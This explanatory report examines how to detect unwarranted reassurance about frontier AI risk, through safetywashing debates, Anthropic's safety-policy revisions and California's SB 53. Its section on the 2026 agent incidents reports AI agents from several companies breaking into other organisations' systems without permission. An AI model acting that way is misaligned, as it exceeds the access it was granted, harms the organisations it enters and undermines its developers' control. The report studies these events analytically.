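# Observable signs of unwarranted reassurance about frontier AI risk

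## What unwarranted reassurance is and how it could be observed

Unwarranted reassurance about frontier AI occurs when people's sense of its danger falls further than the evidence justifies. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and work through long tasks on a computer, and its developers can only guess beforehand at the full range of what it will do.

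In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, China, the EU, the UK, the US and other governments accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes accidents, in which an AI system acts in a way that no one intends, from misuse, in which someone uses a system for a purpose such as building a biological weapon. Catastrophic risk is the chance of either on a scale that threatens a whole society or humanity itself. The term does not cover other concerns about AI, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and faked pictures.

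The companies' main public response to frontier AI risk is the safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that tests AI models, the first frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined them later, and by METR's count in 2025 twelve had done so. Companies also pay for safety research and let outside organisations test their models. This work may lower the risk, but it also gives outsiders a reason to worry less, and it may reduce their worry by more or less than it reduces the risk.

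### The argument about safety-washing

The worry is modeled on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) describes a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to a book that Scholl admits is critical of the company, Chevron spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl thought some AI projects were already doing the same, expected more of it as money and attention flowed into AI safety, and proposed the word "safetywashing". A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018. Scholl also conceded that greenwashing often does some good. For example, hotel signs that ask guests to reuse towels probably help the environment slightly. Useful work can therefore still send a misleading signal,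 so sorting safety work into real and fake will not settle whether an audience has become too calm.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists ways a company could safety-wash. It could focus on whichever safety problem suits it, use "safety" to mean politeness or lack of bias, or show journalists a safety team that has little power. One harm the paper names is "false security", which leads people to do too little about the danger. The closest it comes to a measurement is a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt, in which claims about animal welfare or "natural" production on meat, dairy and egg packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The survey is decent evidence that a label changes what people intend to do, but not of how accurate the label was for any particular farm.

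Later writers extended the argument to safety benchmarks and outside testers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether the benchmarks that researchers use to show progress on AI safety measure it at all. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026), an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, criticized outside testers, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the essayist's experience, people take the testers' silence about human extinction as a sign that matters are not urgent. That is one person's impression, and a critical reply argued that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among its examples. If so, safety work sometimes leads to more precautions. Even the people most afraid of AI may be wrongly reassured. One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* thought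 that the communities worried about extinction had been "far too placated" by the companies' safety teams.

Other critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, sets out what she calls a cynical interpretation, in which industry leaders stress or overstate the risks, and the difficulty of dealing with them, to look like the only people able to help. Regulators then rely on the companies for guidance, and the companies gain control over their own oversight. The result Hiscott fears is still a false sense that everything is under control, because companies can exaggerate the remedy as well as the danger. But some audiences may have started out more frightened than the evidence warranted, and a fall in their fear would be a correction.

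### Definitions and an invented example

"False security" implies a comparison between what people believe and what they ought to believe, so a test for it has to establish both.

Reassurance is a fall in the risk an audience perceives, or in the precautions it takes because of that risk. The audience may be a legislature, the public, insurers or investors. Supported risk is the level of risk that the available evidence justifies believing in, and usually one can know it only as a range. Unwarranted reassurance, or false assurance, is the part of a fall in perceived risk that exceeds the fall in supported risk. If perceived risk goes from p₀ to p₁ while supported risk goes from s₀ to s₁, then

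unwarranted reassurance = (p₀ − p₁) − (s₀ − s₁)

whenever the result is greater than zero.

A hypothetical legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then lowers it to 1% after several companies publish safety frameworks. If the evidence supported 5% before the frameworks and supports 4% after them, because the frameworks do some good, then the drop from 5% to 4% is warranted reassurance and the further drop to 1% is unwarranted.

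In real cases, nobody is given an exact figure like 4%. If the evidence only shows that the risk after the frameworks is between 2% and 5%, the unwarranted part is between one and four percentage points. If the range extends down to 1%, the unwarranted part may be zero.

The formula is a fair measure only for an audience that began close to the supported figure, so levels need checking along with changes. If a second legislator goes from 10% to 4% while the supported figure goes from 5% to 4%, the formula counts five points of unwarranted reassurance, even though the legislator ends up at the figure the evidence supports.

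For the same reason, low perceived risk does not by itself show unwarranted reassurance. A third legislator who has always said 1% may well be wrong, but nobody has reassured them. Perhaps they have never thought about the risk, or perhaps the evidence supports 1%. Where an estimate has fallen, company safety work is only one possible cause. Hiscott points out that risks often stay hidden for a long time, and that this quiet period can mislead people into thinking they are safe. Researchers need separate study designs to distinguish these causes.

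### From safety work to relaxed precautions

A company's safety work can lead to weaker precautions through several steps. Some public signal of the work, such as a framework, a test report or testimony to a committee, reaches an audience. The audience then believes the risk is lower, and drops a precaution or never takes one it otherwise would have. Guest and colleagues described most of these steps under the name "false sense of security problem". One of the precautions they had in mind was a licensing regime for frontier AI development.

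Unwarranted reassurance doesn't require a dishonest company, and safety-washing is only one of the routes to it that Guest and colleagues describe. Sometimes developers fool themselves. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the people scoring it believed it had succeeded. Sometimes a technique works only on present systems, and society concludes that AI is safe in general when the risk is low only for now. Guest and colleagues even say that Microsoft may have done the world a favour by failing to apply existing techniques to its erratic Bing chatbot, because the chatbot's behaviour alerted people to the problem without doing much harm. A fix may also cover one hazard while decision-makers assume it covers the rest.

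The last link, from belief to precaution, can hold even when the belief is correct, because people may take less care when they rightly think they are safer. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, which argued that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, presents a simple model of the effect for AI. A lab's expected payoff is the probability that its system causes no catastrophe, multiplied by the system's value to the lab in that case. When other people do more safety work, each further increase in capability adds less risk, so the lab builds a more capable system. If the lab would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, and there is no ceiling on the value of capability, the probability of survival ends up lower than before. Trammell compares this with aviation, where fewer people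 would crash if aeroplanes had stayed as deadly as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, because no one would fly. The lab in this basic model understands the risk perfectly. Trammell then lets the lab misjudge the risk, and finds that this can shrink the effect, enlarge it or leave it unchanged.

As Trammell says, the assumption of no ceiling is a strong one, and he does not claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. But the model does show that an actor can relax a precaution without holding a false belief. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* observed that the effect requires "meaningful restraint", because an actor who takes no precautions has none to relax. Similarly, a legislature with no AI law cannot weaken one. Reassurance there would take the form of a bill that nobody introduced, which is hard to observe.

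Each kind of indicator gives a view of a different stretch of the chain.

| Indicator | Link it observes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of company safety work; the text of laws and accords | The signal reaching policymakers and, where the text sets or drops a duty, the precaution | Whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed |
| Opinion polls | Belief | Where the belief came from, and whether any precaution followed |
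| Insurance terms, such as an exclusion (a clause that removes a class of losses from cover) | Precaution | Which risk the insurer had in mind |
| Asset prices | The beliefs of people with money at stake, mixed with the profits they expect | Which of the two moved the price |

### What a usable indicator needs

An indicator is something observable, such as a poll answer, a price or a clause, that should differ if an audience is wrongly reassured. Many apparent indicators fail, usually for one of three reasons.

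An indicator has to respond to beliefs about catastrophic risk, not only to other worries about AI. General questions about trust are a poor substitute. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied on-screen prompts about the risks of chatbots. After using the prompts, participants rated the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no corresponding change. The two ratings of correctness covered different periods, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference. Participants may also have read the trust question differently the second time, which would itself be a reason for caution about using it. If trust ratings can stay the same while people change their minds about something as simple as whether the answers are correct, they are unlikely to reflect a change of mind about catastrophe.

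*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in tests of AI models. A high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions, supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim that it can reason like a graduate in general. By the same logic, a poll question on whether AI companies behave responsibly supports a claim about the companies' reputation, but not a claim about catastrophe, which requires a separate question on that subject.

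The indicator must also allow a comparison with supported risk. The invented legislator's 1% does, because it is the probability of a stated event, whereas "somewhat concerned" can't be matched to the evidence in any obvious way. The companies' own documents have been little help in establishing the supported risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the early 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, and none provided for assigning probabilities to anything. They contrast this with NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. Without figures, it may still be possible to compare trends by checking whether an audience became calmer over a period in which the evidence of danger grew.

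An indicator can be evidence of unwarranted reassurance only if it could have shown a different result. The survey experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a check for this. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material. Most packets differed in whether they described AI systems in human terms, but one, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinion detectably at all. Without such a check, a result of "no change" might only mean that the questions were too blunt. Interpretations must also be open to disproof. If an analyst reads falling concern as proof of reassurance, and rising concern as proof that the public is seeing through it, no result could count against the analyst's claim.

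### Why every verdict is conditional

An environmental campaigner who accuses a company of greenwashing can measure its carbon emissions, but there is no comparable way to measure catastrophic AI risk. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* notes that the leading experts disagree wildly about the probability of extinction. They also disagree about how much any given piece of safety work should reassure anyone. Collman and colleagues believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence at the present level of understanding, so for them hardly any reassurance could be warranted. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to people who understand what the test covers. On that view, a good result should lower a sensible person's estimate of the risk at least a little.

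The size of a warranted fall also depends on how high one thinks the risk was at the start. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, borrows a scenario in which unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan also considers a starting risk of 25%, where a regime that cuts the accumulated hazard in the same proportion lowers the chance to 10%. He presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The regime justifies a fall of 35 points on the first assumption and 15 on the second, so an audience whose estimate fell by 20 points would be 15 points too cautious in the first case and five points too calm in the second.

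Anyone who reports unwarranted reassurance therefore has to state the assumption behind the finding. Someone who thinks the frameworks lowered the risk by less than four points will find the invented legislator's reassurance unwarranted, while someone who thinks they lowered it by four will conclude that the legislator read the evidence correctly.

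## Anthropic's safety framework and what it can support

How much a safety framework should lower estimates of risk depends on what the company promises and how likely it is to keep those promises. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and the February 2026 revision dropped a promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

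### The policy of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its safety framework around catastrophes, meaning harm directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it either made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for an early ability to copy itself and operate alone.

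Each level had its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that hackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It could release such a model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to give warning while effective compute could still grow roughly sixfold before the model became as dangerous as the threshold implied. If a model set off the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had put the safeguards in place or, if the warning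 was a false alarm, written better tests.

Anthropic made a general promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and ruled out excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals had one too.

The promise had limits from the start. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, and Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling recklessly. So a reader could rely on the pause only as long as the board left it in place. Anthropic nevertheless called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable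 aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's proposals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Anthropic's record under the old policy

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting the company to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it did so for Claude Opus 4 after testers found that the model might help novices make bioweapons. Anyone who lowered their estimate of that particular danger because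 of the safeguards was responding to a real precaution.

After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls in the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk, but it was assessing its own work. The three-day delay hardly matters, but a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities makes the model look safer than it is, and without the buffer Anthropic might not have stopped in time.

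Obsolete found a more substantial lapse. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests for its warning signs, before it trained an ASL-3 model. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

### Version 3.0, clause by clause

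Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In the introduction, Anthropic attributes the end of its old pledge to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

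Section 1 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It covers four dangers: models that help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, models that help expert teams make far worse ones, models with the opportunity to sabotage an AI company or a government from within, and models that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that each danger is under control. For the simpler weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones and expects to meet its own recommendation. For automated research, it recommends that developers prevent even the most capable states from stealing or misusing a model. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its development work, improve its testing and publish reports, but it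 says it cannot guarantee the result.

Section 2 introduces the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic publishes and then grades itself on. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to water them down just because it can't reach them. By April 2026 it had met two, launching its planned security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. An outsider can check that a project has begun, but can learn little from its launch about how far the risk has fallen. A Roadmap of 19 October adds a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

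Risk Reports, the subject of section 3, come closest to a statement of supported risk. Every three to six months Anthropic must assess all its public models, and any internal model that adds significant risk. It must estimate how much danger remains from each threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. This partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues that the companies' frameworks did not cover remaining risk. But Anthropic does not have to give a probability or an upper limit for the risk, so two readers of the same report could still arrive at very different figures for it.

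The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Anthropic ruled out a similar excuse in 2023.

The framework requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see an almost complete report and publish their findings. In April 2026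 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for a review and approve the reviewers.

Section 4 adds a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether the results were safe. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic commits not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

What remains of the promise to delay is in Appendix A, where it depends on competitors.

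| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed the rivals' precautions, and delay until it does |
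| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close and cannot show that its risk is contained | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the appendix omits, and it describes the race that most worries people who fear catastrophe. Anthropic later added a sentence on such cases to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the July 2026 version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic calls this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing.

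### Reasons, objections and replies

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. A single company may be unable to provide some of the protection needed at higher levels, and Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated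 the purpose. An executive told the magazine *TIME*, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule in practice, but he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite the plan whenever it likes, so readers have to trust the company. He also points out that if the recommendations in section 1 describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is, by its own account, doing too little.

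*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, on balance sides with Anthropic on honesty, preferring an open admission of limits to a promise the company would not keep. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, because that depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies respond. The admission did at least give outsiders a chance to correct their estimates.

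It is less clear how much people who relied on Anthropic's 2023 pledge should correct their estimates of the risk, because the company's explanation for the change also casts doubt on the old pledge. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would have let less careful developers take over, the pledge was never worth much in a close race, and anyone who took great comfort from it was too calm from 2023 onwards. If the company is wrong, the pledge did reduce the risk, and people who took comfort from it became too calm in February 2026, unless they noticed the change. Circumstances could also have changed in between, so that a pause would have helped in 2023 but would do harm now. In each case, a person who still relies on the 2023 pledge has misjudged what Anthropic has agreed to do.

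### The agent incidents of 2026

In the months after the rewrite, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a chronology. In July OpenAI said its AI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At the end of that month Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported an incident, which it blamed on a misconfigured test that let its model reach the internet. In September, after inquiries from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates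 AI, also saw agents try to hack a Canadian government website. It thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

All four companies had published safety frameworks, so a framework does not guarantee that a company can keep its agents under control. Several of the incidents happened during testing, which also produces much of the evidence for a Risk Report. Google disclosed its incident four months after it happened, so an observer in July who took the company's silence as a good sign would have been mistaken.

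The incidents are weaker evidence about the dangers the frameworks mainly address. Nobody was close to a catastrophe of the size Anthropic defined in 2023, and the four dangers in section 1 of version 3.0 do not include hacking as such. The break-ins also do not show that the safeguards against biological weapons failed. They bear most directly on sabotage, where Anthropic wants developers to argue that their models will not work against them. That is harder to argue about a model that has already entered systems without permission. Three organisations in 141,000 runs is weak evidence of a low rate, because a run in which the model had no route to the outside is little guide to what it would have done with one. Nobody can say how many incidents the frameworks prevented, because there is no comparable group of companies without them.

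Anthropic responded with a pause that no pledge required. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. On 30 November, shortly after its stock-market listing, it postponed its next model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, moved from November to January. The company also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

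These pauses are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again accept a commercial cost for safety. They don't restore the old pledge, because Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful work can make the risks very small. Nolan reports that, days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. A six-week delay is compatible with both the coalition's verdict and Amodei's view.

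### The outdated citation as an indicator

Because Anthropic dates the revisions to its safety framework, an analyst can look for outdated citations, which are passages in official documents that still rely on a company's safety commitment after the company has changed or dropped it. These documents might include committee reports, regulators' guidance or explanatory notes to laws such as California's SB 53. An outdated citation shows that its author is wrong about a particular point of the company's precautions, and the analyst can establish this without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

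The count begins with a register of commitments and the dates between which each was in force.

| Anthropic's commitment | In force | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | September 2023 to February 2026 | A commitment to delay that depends on competitors |
| Test at least every three months | September 2023 to October 2024 | A six-month interval |
| Define tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | September 2023 to October 2024 or March 2025 | A promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |

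The date in the last row is uncertain because Anthropic's spokesperson pointed Obsolete to the October 2024 revision, but the policy's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025. The website's summary for that month mentions only the replacement, so an analyst cannot rely on it and has to compare the full texts of successive versions.

The next step is to choose a set of documents in advance, such as every committee report on AI from certain legislatures over three years, and search it for the company and its framework. Two people should then independently judge whether each passage relies on the commitment or merely mentions it. "Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause" only records a past promise and remains true, while "Further rules on training are unnecessary, because developers have committed to pause" relies on that promise. The readers should also exclude any passage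 that cites a broken promise as a reason for regulation, since its author is evidently not reassured.

The result is a share:

outdated share = outdated citations ÷ all citations that rely on a company's commitment

Suppose 40 documents mention safety frameworks, ten of them rely on a commitment in one, and four of those ten rely on a commitment that has lapsed. The share is 40%, because the analyst should divide by the ten documents that rely on a commitment rather than by all 40. The analyst should count documents written after a commitment changed separately from older ones still in use. Citing the pledge in a 2025 report was not a mistake, but an office that still works from that report in 2027 is making one. The analyst should also record whether each change weakened or strengthened the commitment, since an official who missed the Trust's new powers over external review would, if anything,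 be too worried.

The count excludes some outdated descriptions that help to explain it. In June 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA research database of AI policies, still described the October 2024 version, in which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards. AGORA is not a government body, so its entry does not count as an outdated citation, but a legislative aide who consulted it could easily write one.

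The main alternative explanation for an outdated citation is ordinary delay, since officials copy from earlier documents and update them slowly, whatever the subject. If the same committees cite lapsed environmental or banking standards just as often, the share of outdated citations mostly reflects how they work and is little evidence about AI. If they keep up with changes that strengthen a company's framework but miss those that weaken it, reassurance becomes a more likely explanation.

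Even then, the share measures errors about commitments. Treating it as a measure of unwarranted reassurance requires a further assumption about how the pledge affected the risk. Suppose a legislator lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% because of the pledge, and the evidence at the time supported that change. If the end of the pledge raised the supported estimate to 4.6%, a legislator who missed the news and stayed at 4% is now 0.6 percentage points too low, although nobody has said anything new to reassure them. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would not have made the world safer, the end of the pledge did not raise the risk, and the legislator's mistake was lowering the estimate in the first place.

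## California's SB 53: lawmakers citing company safety frameworks

An official who relies on an outdated citation has lost track of a company's promises. An accurate citation can be harder to interpret, because an official may cite a safety framework to argue that a law is unnecessary or to support a law that copies it. California is a good place to look for both arguments, because its lawmakers debated two frontier AI bills in two years, and the governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

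### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect its systems against intruders and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

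Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Meta, prominent AI researchers and members of Congress among the opponents of SB 1047. On 15 August 2024, eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*, they asked him to veto the bill, and their request came before the Legislature had passed it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes one of their objections, that nobody can expect developers to completely control what users do with a model. By contrast, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation.

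Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said any rules should rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

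He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, an incident-reporting system, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models. The group cited as a warning the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies know the most about the risks of their own models, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have access to that knowledge. Wiener put many of the recommendations into SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

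### The duties that disappeared

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

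Lawmakers removed some of the stronger duties when Wiener replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, and the rest while SB 53 was before the Assembly.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Company explains its decision | Company summarises its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
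| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Company states whether it has it | No duty |
| Changing which companies the law covers | State board makes rules | Attorney General makes rules | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Redacted records open to the public | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends the state confidential summaries |

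SB 53's penalties are also smaller than SB 1047's. Under SB 1047, a company whose model caused serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The committee's September 2025 analysis gives a maximum of $1 million per violation for SB 53, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

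Some of the cuts are in the definitions. The July version counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the enacted law counts it only if it causes death or injury. A similar condition applies to loss of control over a model. A company might therefore not have to report a break-in by one of its agents, like those of 2026, unless the break-in injured someone, did catastrophic damage, or involved the agent deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The July version also treated helping a person carry out a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, but the enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

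A few changes made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage, and the final law lowered the number of people to 50. The final text also requires a company to "comply with" its framework, words missing from the corresponding clause in the July version.

### Finding (l)

SB 53 opens with findings, in which the California Legislature explains why it is acting. In finding (l), the Legislature acknowledges that the major developers have voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It then says that not all developers' reporting is consistent and sufficient to protect the public, and concludes that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

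The sentence begins with "While", and its praise for the companies' efforts is a concession before a demand for regulation. The Legislature is using the frameworks as a starting point for its own rule. Someone who read only the first clause might think the Legislature found those efforts reassuring.

The complaint in finding (l), however, is only about the quality of the companies' reporting. It does not address whether the frameworks make a catastrophe less likely. A developer could publish consistent and accurate reports about a model that remains very dangerous. The Legislature seems to have been aware of this, since it wrote in finding (p) that safety will also depend on how much care the developers take.

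The rest of the law only partly provides what the Legislature calls for in finding (l). It makes reporting mandatory, but the committee says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Because the Legislature has already called the existing frameworks a best practice, a company could meet part of this requirement by describing how its framework resembles its rivals' frameworks.

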